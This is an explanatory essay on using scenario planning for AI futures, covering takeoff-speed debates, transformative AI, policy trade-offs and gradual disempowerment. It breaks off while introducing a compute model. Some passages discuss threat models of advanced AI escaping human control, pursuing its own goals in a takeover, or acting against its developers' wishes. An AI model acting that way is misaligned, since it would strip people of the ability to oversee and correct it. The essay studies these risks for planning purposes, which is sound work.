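# Using Scenarios to Explore a Range of AI Development Paths

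## Scenarios, forecasts and the idea of a sudden arrival

Scenario planning is a way to make decisions when nobody can predict the future with much confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold, then work out how a decision made today would fare in each. American military strategists developed the method in the late 1950s, oil companies took it up around 1970, and researchers and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Much early thinking about advanced AI concentrated on a single scenario in which a machine as capable as a human appears suddenly and something far more capable follows soon after. Scenario planners consider that possibility alongside others, such as slow improvement over decades or rapid progress that stalls.

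A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold. Its writer presents it as plausible but need not think it likely. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios written together for comparison. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability.

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2030 AI will do most of a junior accountant's work. In 2031 anyone can check whether this happened, and a forecaster who makes many such claims builds up a track record. A scenario on the same subject might describe AI systems taking over routine bookkeeping in 2028 and accounting firms no longer hiring graduates. A few years later the firms have too few experienced people to check the AI's work, a series of errors goes unnoticed, and regulators require a human signature on every audit. Even if nobody believes this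 will happen, the scenario is useful if it makes a firm notice that today's juniors are the people who would later check the AI's work, which a firm would not learn from the forecast alone.

Forecasts about AI also depend heavily on which milestone forecasters are asked to date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers from 2023. The median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. A year earlier, the same two estimates were 2060 and 2164.

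Definitions of human-level AI vary, but the term broadly means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Many writers prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, require only that a system perform as well as people on "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". A system could meet that definition years before it outperformed humans at every task.

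A trajectory is the course over time of some quantity, such as AI capability, adoption or computing power. One scenario usually contains several trajectories, and they can move differently. For example, capability may rise steeply while most businesses carry on as before. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, and find the task length at which it succeeds at that rate. A 50 percent time horizon of eight hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. The same system's time horizon will be shorter at an 80 percent success rate.

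### The intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The sudden-arrival view is that human-level AI will come with little warning and that a fast takeoff will soon follow.

The reasoning behind the fast takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to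 tell them how to keep it under control. The writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes both the argument and the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on a date. It matters more that Good did not say how fast the explosion would be, and that his argument starts from a machine already far beyond any human, which leaves open how long it would take to get there from human level.

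The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's three cases in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed determines what people could still do once takeoff had begun. Over decades, governments could draft laws, see how they worked and improve them, whereas in a fast takeoff people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Many people would call a one-year takeoff fast, but Bostrom would call it moderate.

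To think about speed, Bostrom used a simple ratio:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If recalcitrance is constant and human researchers supply a steady effort, intelligence grows linearly. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of further improvement. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. Good's feedback loop can therefore produce an explosion only if recalcitrance stays low enough.

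Bostrom expected both terms to change in ways that would speed up the takeoff. Reaching human level would attract money and talent, and after the crossover the system's own efforts would add to those of the people working on it. Recalcitrance might fall because a project could buy much more hardware or let its system read everything that people have written. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but that a slow one couldn't be ruled out.

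Grace was not persuaded, and thought the approach to the crossover was the weakest step. Grace gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next round of improvements comes only very slightly sooner. Google would approach the crossover only if its own products provided nearly everything its staff relied on. The ratio clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because there are no agreed units for intelligence or recalcitrance.

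Bostrom also kept the speed of takeoff separate from the date of human-level AI. The idea of a sudden arrival combines the claim that human-level AI will come with little warning and the claim that it will then improve quickly, but either could be true without the other. Human-level AI could come after many years of visible progress and still be followed by a fast takeoff, or it could come as a surprise and then improve only gradually. Speed can also be a concern even if takeoff lasts longer than minutes or days. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a period in which the world must handle major challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to.

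### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Scenario planning began with a similar difficulty in the 1950s, when RAND's analysts were advising the American military on nuclear war, an event with almost no history to learn from. They usually compared thousands of possible weapons systems by computer and picked the best. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a history of the method, describes a 1957 RAND survey in which the strategists Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann objected that this approach covered only part of the problem. "Statistical uncertainty" concerns random variation, such as how many missiles out of a hundred will fail to launch, and analysts can calculate it. "Real uncertainty", which more computing did not remove, comes from differences in people's assumptions and objectives, including how they weigh civilian lives against military ones.

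Kahn's answer was the scenario, which RAND analysts began to use in the late 1950s. He described scenarios as accounts of "some hypothetical sequence of events" and expected them to show how a given situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Laying out these choices makes a scenario useful for decisions because it shows where somebody could have acted differently.

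Analysts now call this kind of problem deep uncertainty, meaning that neither the odds nor the full list of outcomes is known. The standard way to analyse a decision is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, and choose the action with the best average result. An insurer can do this for house fires because it has decades of claims data, but no such record exists for the arrival of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They also point out that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, do help with prediction, so only some of the uncertainty about AI is deep.

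In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a later RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed asking which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. People can make progress on the first question even while they disagree about the forecast.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped to found the Hudson Institute, which sold scenario work to companies as well as governments. The best-known corporate user was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where the planner Pierre Wack had read about Kahn's approach. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gave an insider's account of the work at Shell. He argued that forecasters mostly assume tomorrow will resemble today. Their forecasts are often right, so managers learn to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when a major shift comes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast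 of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, was not much better. The planners combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and French policy on oil, into four scenarios that managers could not use. They then began to study what each major actor in the oil market wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, which would give its government a reason to raise prices rather than output. Saudi Arabia had a reason to leave oil in the ground because its enormous reserves would earn more than it could usefully spend. No producer had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Wack concluded that a supply squeeze was close to certain and that only its timing and the responses to it were open. He compared this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges,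 which lets people predict that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days.

In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios to Shell's top management. Three assumed a disruption of the oil supply and differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed that enough oil would be available, and the planners wrote them largely to show how much would have to go right. One required three things the planners called miracles: huge discoveries everywhere at once, producers happy to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no wars or accidents in a market without spare capacity.

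The planners foresaw the disruption but expected it in 1975, about two years after it came with the Arab oil embargo in the autumn of 1973. In the months after they presented the scenarios in 1972, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack concluded that a plausible document changes little unless it alters how managers picture the world, and he redesigned the 1973 scenarios to do that.

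Shell's experience made the method famous, and the story has been exaggerated over time. Harvard Business Review (2013) held that Shell's scenario practice "has never really been about predicting the future". Fosbrook goes further, calling a direct link between the scenarios and Shell's commercial success questionable and arguing that business publishers had an interest in promoting the legend. Wack's account supports the narrower claim that close study of what the main actors wanted revealed a coming break that extrapolating past demand would have missed.

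### What could happen and what should happen

The Shell scenarios were exploratory, meaning that they started from the present and described what could happen. Normative scenarios start from a future that somebody wants and describe how to get there. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) adopts an existing classification that includes both types and a third, predictive scenarios, which describe what will happen and so are close to forecasts.

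Their own study is a small example of exploratory work on AI. They asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write short stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They then sorted the harms described in the stories of 119 participants. A normative exercise on the same subject might start from a news industry in 2035 that readers trust and can afford, and work backwards to the laws and business models that would have produced it.

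The two kinds of scenario are easy to mix up, since a writer who hopes for an outcome can easily make it look easier to reach than it is. The exploratory kind is the natural choice for finding dangers. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies use it by reasoning forward from the present to several possible futures, then examining each one for risks.

Governments, international bodies, research institutes and small forecasting groups now produce AI scenarios. Some write short, contrasting scenarios for policymakers, and others follow a single path in detail, sometimes month by month. Sarma and colleagues want American agencies to add such scenarios to their contingency planning, including ones in which AGI arrives within a few years.

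## Deciding whether to plan for one path or several

A government that writes AI scenarios has to decide how many paths to take seriously. Every extra scenario takes staff time, and a plan that tries to cover everything may cover nothing well. The argument for preparing for a range of paths rests on four claims:

- The evidence available today does not single out one path.
- AI can transform society before human-level AI exists, or without it.
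- Different paths call for different preparation.
- Planners who attend to only one path leave people unprepared for the others.

The argument for planning for several paths would fail if the evidence clearly pointed to one path, or if the same preparation served every path equally well. The claim about transformation also matters because, if AI had little effect until it reached human level, planners could reasonably focus on the moment it reached that level.

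### What the evidence leaves open

People who try to predict AI have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies risks from AI, points out that AI experts' predictions differ widely and change with the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters have not done much better. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and one analysis found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different questions, was more favourable but still found AI questions harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, to estimate the largest risks to humanity. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about AI.

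Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI systems would score on standard tests. On a mathematics test, the actual score was at the far upper end of the range they had predicted. A planner therefore has some reason to allow for faster progress than forecasters expect, but can't tell from test scores how quickly businesses will adopt AI or whether progress will continue.

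People disagree about the nature of AI as well as its timing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, sorts current opinion into three views. On the "mirage" view, today's systems are overhyped and will disappoint. On the "normal technology" view, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and the main difficulty is spreading it through society well. On the "autonomous power" view, today's systems are early versions of far more capable ones that may escape human control.

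The Federation gives less weight to the mirage view, which it treats as a useful caution against hype about particular products, and does most of its analysis with the other two. A range of paths need not include every path that somebody believes in, and a planner can prepare for two paths while thinking one much more likely. The evidence supports only the claim that nobody can yet say with confidence which path AI will take. The OECD has also concluded that it cannot rule out any of the paths it considered.

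### Transformation without human-level AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed defining "transformative AI" by its effects rather than its abilities. AI is transformative if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition leaves open how the AI works and whether it resembles a human mind. A set of programs that discovered medicines and materials fast enough to remake the economy would count even if it could not hold a conversation. The definition excludes a machine with every human ability if it is too expensive for anyone to use.

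In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gave a fuller picture of how this could happen. He described superintelligence as a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document, designing a chip or checking software. Most earlier writers had imagined a single agent with its own goals. Together the services could do any task, including developing new services. This creates a version of Good's feedback loop, because better services speed up the research that produces the next ones. But the improvement happens across a whole research process that includes people, and no single machine has to rewrite itself. On this account, there might never be a day when a human-level machine arrives, and a planner waiting for that day would miss the change.

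Drexler's account depends on the services remaining fairly separate. If a company joined them into one system and let that system plan and act on its own, it would have something much closer to the single agent. AI development since 2019 has partly moved in that direction. The Federation of American Scientists describes the leading systems of May 2026 as general-purpose, with one system able to analyse scientific material, write software and help plan a long series of tasks, although it does some of these much better than others.

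AI could change a great deal without meeting Karnofsky's very demanding definition. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) therefore distinguishes three levels of change. All three are "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo the change however much will, knowledge and money it had. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

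| Level | What changes | Historical parallel | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of life, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important areas of life, usually with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models that let people direct computers in ordinary speech |
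| Radically transformative | Human welfare and progress, on a scale that breaks long-standing trends | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can between them do most paid work |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row of the table, not the middle one, so two writers who use the phrase may mean very different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the surveillance and drone examples required only wider use of technology that already existed. They also thought AI could have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution without reaching full human-level intelligence, and they cite Drexler's AI services as one way this could happen.

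They admit that any judgement about which kind of AI leads to which level will be subjective. They also note that historians disagree about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to the steam engine, and that several technologies probably drove it together. Even so, the claim that AI can transform society without human-level ability is the best supported of the four, because electricity and nuclear weapons transformed society without any intelligence.

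Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) applied the same thinking in an early survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. Previous surveys had mostly asked when machines would reach human level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided such terms and asked when AI could feasibly do a given share of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical person. They defined human tasks as all the tasks that people are currently paid to do.

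Respondents considered five scenarios. In three, many AI systems could divide the work, while in the other two a single broadly capable system had to do it all. For each, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would be feasible. The median answers, in years from 2018, were as follows.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
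| Many systems do 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Many systems do 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One system does 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Many systems do 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One system does 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028 and 99 percent of them by 2068. If the researchers had asked only about the 99 percent scenario, they would have missed four decades in which AI might be able to do most paid work. They also avoided asking for a single date because large changes from earlier AI could alter the pace of later research, for example by prompting a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An expert who works on today's systems may forecast the technology well but not foresee such changes.

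The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because respondents answered before the rise of large language models. The answers were also questionable at the time. Respondents from the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than those from the two general conferences, so the result depended partly on whom the researchers asked. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers counted as "never". When the researchers asked directly what share of tasks AI could do in ten years, the median answer was 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with only even odds of reaching 50 percent by then.

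### How preparation differs

The three views of AI that the Federation of American Scientists describes lead to different policies. People who think AI is a mirage will want the government to prosecute fraudulent claims and protect savers from a financial bubble. Those who think it is a normal technology will want to help schools, firms and public agencies adapt. Those who expect autonomous power will care most about controlling the most advanced systems, overseeing the supply of computing power and securing data centres. The Federation argues that policymakers cannot avoid assuming something about AI's future, so they should at least state their assumptions.

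The choice also depends heavily on whether there will be warning signs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask whether smaller transformations will come before larger ones, and they find no firm answer in history. Steam power changed a few industries before it changed society more broadly, while nuclear weapons transformed warfare but led to no broader change. If smaller changes come first, a government can use what it learns from one industry to write laws for the rest, but if radical change comes without them, the government will need laws, staff and emergency plans in place beforehand.

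Many measures would be useful whichever path AI takes. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends in what AI can do, and forums in which countries can coordinate. They expect these to be worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods quite unlike today's. Other policies make sense only on particular assumptions. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming that powerful AI is coming soon, while one that waits to see how the job market responds is assuming that it isn't.

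Only some government policies need to differ depending on which path AI development takes. Even then, a government can prepare for more than one path at once, for instance by retraining workers while guarding data centres. The choice is harder when a policy would help on one path and do harm on another. A ban on publishing capable models might prevent a catastrophe if those models are close to escaping human control, but otherwise it might deprive hospitals and small firms of tools they need to defend themselves.

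Some evidence suggests that attention to human-level AI crowded out other possibilities. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that past forecasts had most often targeted general or high-level machine intelligence. Researchers had made little effort to forecast other forms of advanced AI that could transform society, such as Drexler's AI services, or to judge how likely they were. This research gap does not prove that governments were less ready as a result. Work on one path can also help with others, and the case for concentrating on the sudden path depends heavily on how often it does.

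### The case for concentrating on the sudden path

Someone can accept that AI's development is uncertain and still think that nearly all the effort should go to preparing for a fast takeoff. If takeoff were fast, people would have only the preparations they had already made, whereas on a gradual path they could correct their mistakes as they went.

The harm might also be permanent. A society can recover from a badly designed retraining programme or a wave of fraud, but it might not recover from losing control of a system much more capable than itself. Ordinary institutions exist to handle gradual change. Courts, regulators, unions and elected governments have dealt with electricity, cars and the internet, often slowly and not always well. They will turn to AI as its effects appear, whether or not anyone writes a scenario about it. An extra hour of planning therefore adds more on the path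 those institutions cannot handle.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about early arrival. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators could have to improvise. If it comes only in 2050, a government that prepared early will have spent some money sooner than necessary, but it will still have the staff and the testing facilities. They add that planning for the more difficult scenarios often produces tools that work in the easier ones. If that holds for AI, planning mainly for the sudden path will leave people less exposed on the other paths than those who favor planning for several assume.

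These are good reasons to give the sudden path a large share of the effort. They are weaker as reasons to give it everything.

Preparing for gradual change also takes time. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry from job to job would each need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that started only when jobs began to disappear would leave people unprotected in the worst years. Gradual change may also be fast. Electricity needed new power stations and wiring, while much of what AI needs to spread is already in place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could bring change on the scale of electricity in a much shorter time. Businesses might then struggle to find new work for the people whose tasks AI had taken over.

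Gradual AI development could also cause permanent harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of surveillance. A government that used existing AI to watch everyone could make organised opposition nearly impossible, and its citizens might never get the chance to correct the mistake.

Precaution also has drawbacks, which people tend to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot, restrictions that hold back defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody starts because of the rules. The inventions lost with that research can't be counted, while a catastrophe is easy to picture, so a planner who compares the two can easily justify spending almost any amount to prevent the catastrophe. The argument from permanent harm can support ever more precaution unless the planner also asks how likely the harm is and how much a given measure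 would reduce it.

Only some of the tools that planners build for the sudden path will help on other paths. Staff who can test a dangerous model can also test one that a hospital wants to buy, but better data centre security won't help an accountant who has lost a job.

### Whether ordinary institutions would cope

The assumption that existing institutions will manage gradual change deserves the closest look, because the rest of the case for concentrating on the sudden path depends on it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives one of the fullest accounts of the gradual path. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that society will absorb it at the pace of earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal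 technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations decide to use those products, and then change how they work to benefit from them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not produce a sudden change in the economy. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

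"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI can transform society without superintelligence, a concept it considers incoherent as usually defined. It also strongly agrees that different paths need different preparation, and argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. But it rejects fast takeoff, so it does not accept that the evidence leaves the sudden path open. It presents its account as the median outcome and admits that this is not certain. A government that planned only for that gradual path could be unprepared if AI developed differently. The paper's policy advice partly guards against this by urging governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

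In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download follow the best ones within months. Restrictions would delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most, and for a longer delay governments would have to keep extending their control over what people may build and publish. The response to malicious programs on the early internet is an example of resilience. Better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws provided the defence, and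 nobody had to restrict access to computers.

The essay says that "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and attackers can use a new AI capability at once, while organisations are slow to adopt it. Resilience also requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together, and the essay concedes that the United States government is not good at this. So even two of the leading advocates of the gradual view think that ordinary institutions will cope only if somebody improves them. Preparing for the gradual path therefore includes making those improvements.

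A more troubling reply is that a slow path could end as badly as a sudden one. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their future without a sudden takeoff and without any AI system setting out to seize power. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states have less reason to care what people want.

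After some decades, people might have little influence left, even though no single decision took it away and each step looked sensible to whoever took it. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper AI will undercut a firm that does not, and a government may come to depend more on tax from AI companies than on tax from wages. These changes can also reinforce one another, because firms can spend some of the profit from replacing people on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

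This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence so far to test it. People would have years to notice what was happening and vote against it, but they would also lose some of their leverage, since a strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. The main dispute is whether institutions will keep needing human work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, and that supervising and controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. If AI comes to do nearly everything better and more cheaply, including the supervision, their reassurance fails and the worry about disempowerment becomes much stronger.

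If gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility, even an unlikely one, planners cannot assume that the gradual path would be safe without preparation. Preparing for a sudden takeover would not help much, because there would be no escaped system to detect and shut down.

### Dividing the effort

More recent work has moved away from a choice between the sudden path and the gradual one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what happens in the world. They argue that many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the improvement of AI. People who defend existing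 professions and rules tend to make the opposite mistake. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain the difference. An enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic will answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but then ask how regulators could speed up drug testing without making it less safe.

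This position accepts most of the argument for a range. Its authors expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want a broad set of defences, of which getting AI systems to behave as intended is only one. They are more open than Narayanan and Kapoor were in 2025 about whether the evidence rules out a sudden path. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan regular tests for early warning of it, although expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first tests. They still believe the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities.

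That last claim is the most open to challenge. Bottlenecks slow anyone who has to work through institutions, such as a company that needs approval for a drug. They do much less to slow an attacker, as Kapoor and Narayanan already acknowledged. They might also do little to slow an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, since it would not wait for anyone to adopt it. The bottleneck argument is therefore more convincing about jobs and economic growth than about loss of control.

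Sarma and colleagues accept that the evidence leaves several paths open and that some preparation depends on the path, and they warn planners against settling on one comfortable future. Their review is about AGI, so they say little about the claim that AI could transform society without it. They advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than when AGI will arrive. Their model is defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. However, they mostly assume that investment and progress will continue. They call a long stagnation plausible but do not work it out in detail, so a government that followed their review would know more about what to do if AGI arrived early than if investment and progress stalled.

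They do not recommend equal effort on every path either. For security, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building a testing laboratory too soon. Governments should act on security when a capability first appears in testing, before anyone can buy it. On jobs and wages, governments can respond to what they observe, provided they have already built the programmes they will need. They should continue to support research and training whatever the forecasts. This division gives the sudden path priority where delay would be most dangerous and leaves room for measures that only a gradual path would require. The exact shares would depend on how likely each path is and how much each measure would achieve, which planners can test with numbers.

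Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence comes in time. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests asking, for any proposal, what evidence would change the decision, whether it is likely to arrive before the harm or benefit is locked in, and whether anyone could collect it sooner. Employment statistics come out every month, so a government can hope to see a gradual loss of jobs while there is still time to act. A fast takeoff might not leave that time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the institutions they recommend will not be ready, and they advise governments to start with what they can do quickly.

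## Judging how likely a sudden jump is

A planner who includes the sudden path in a set of scenarios still has to decide how much weight to give it. People who call AI progress sudden may mean that powerful AI will arrive early, that AI will improve quickly, or that there will be a discontinuity, a single step that brings far more progress than the earlier trend would predict. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others.

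Suppose an AI test score stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year, and that a system scoring 150 could run its own research. On the current trend, AI would reach 150 in five years. If 120 turns out to be enough, that ability arrives sooner, but the trend is unchanged. If the score starts to climb by 25 points a year, AI reaches 150 in two years, but anyone watching the score would have warning. In a discontinuity, a new model would score 150 tomorrow, and progress might then return to 10 points a year.

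### How fast a slow takeoff could be

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the main method of training AI from human feedback, proposed a test of takeoff speed that does not require a unit of intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

At its recent growth rate of roughly 3 percent a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19 percent a year. So in a "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow about six times as fast as it does now, and the first one-year doubling could follow soon afterwards.

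AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied the same ratio to estimates of past output. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the industrial revolution was slow by this test. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, but the more recent record supports Christiano's expectation that slower growth comes before faster growth.

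Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds a machine that can do all of an engineer's work, somebody will probably build one that does most of it and needs help with the rest. That weaker machine would already be very valuable and would change the economy and the balance of military power. On this view, AI would have large effects earlier than it would in a fast takeoff.

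Someone who expects gradual progress can still be alarmed by it. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events as people do today, and that even an American president could not stop them. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano calling the field's course over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". The warning does not depend on a sudden jump, because governments may have no time to respond if AI improves smoothly but very fast.

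### The case for a break

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks AI could go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with little in between. He points to human evolution, which proceeded by small steps and produced a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same basic design. Yet humans have landed on the moon, which is far more than three times what chimpanzees have achieved. Small changes in how a mind works can apparently make an enormous difference to what it can do.

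Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes on average slightly fewer than one other atom to split, but grows exponentially if the average is slightly more than one. A small improvement in AI could similarly bring it to the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, so that ability could go undeveloped for a long time. AI companies look for useful abilities and compete to sell them, so they are less likely to pass up such a large gain. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether useful intermediate systems exist and whether people would use them. Yudkowsky doubts both. Even if such systems exist, he thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep them out of much of the economy until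 a far stronger system arrived.

That doubt also shows a weakness in measuring takeoff by world output. Suppose AI produces 1 percent of world output and AI production grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 12 percent in the first year and 83 percent in the second. The economy appears to jump suddenly, although AI production has stayed on the same trend. Output could also reveal a takeoff too late, if an AI system gained a decisive military or political advantage before it had much effect on the economy.

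### Jumps in earlier technologies

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies have jumped in the past. It asked the public and its own contacts to suggest technologies that might have improved abruptly, offered rewards for good examples, and collected data on nearly forty trends. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If aircraft range had been growing by 10 kilometres a year and a new aircraft added 1,000, that would count as a 100-year discontinuity.

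Researchers found ten events in the history of technology that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and about fifty that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Because the researchers went looking for suspected jumps, these counts overstate how common jumps are among technologies in general. But large jumps do happen, so a planner can't dismiss one in AI as unprecedented.

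The size of a jump also depends on what people measure. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years of progress at once in energy per kilogram of explosive, but the researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. An AI system could likewise be a huge advance in ability but cost too much for most employers to use.

### When AI does AI research

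History has no example of a technology that did the research needed to improve itself, so researchers have built models of how that might go. Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, published an influential one in 2023. It multiplies three quantities:

*Effective compute = money spent on training × computation per dollar × software efficiency*

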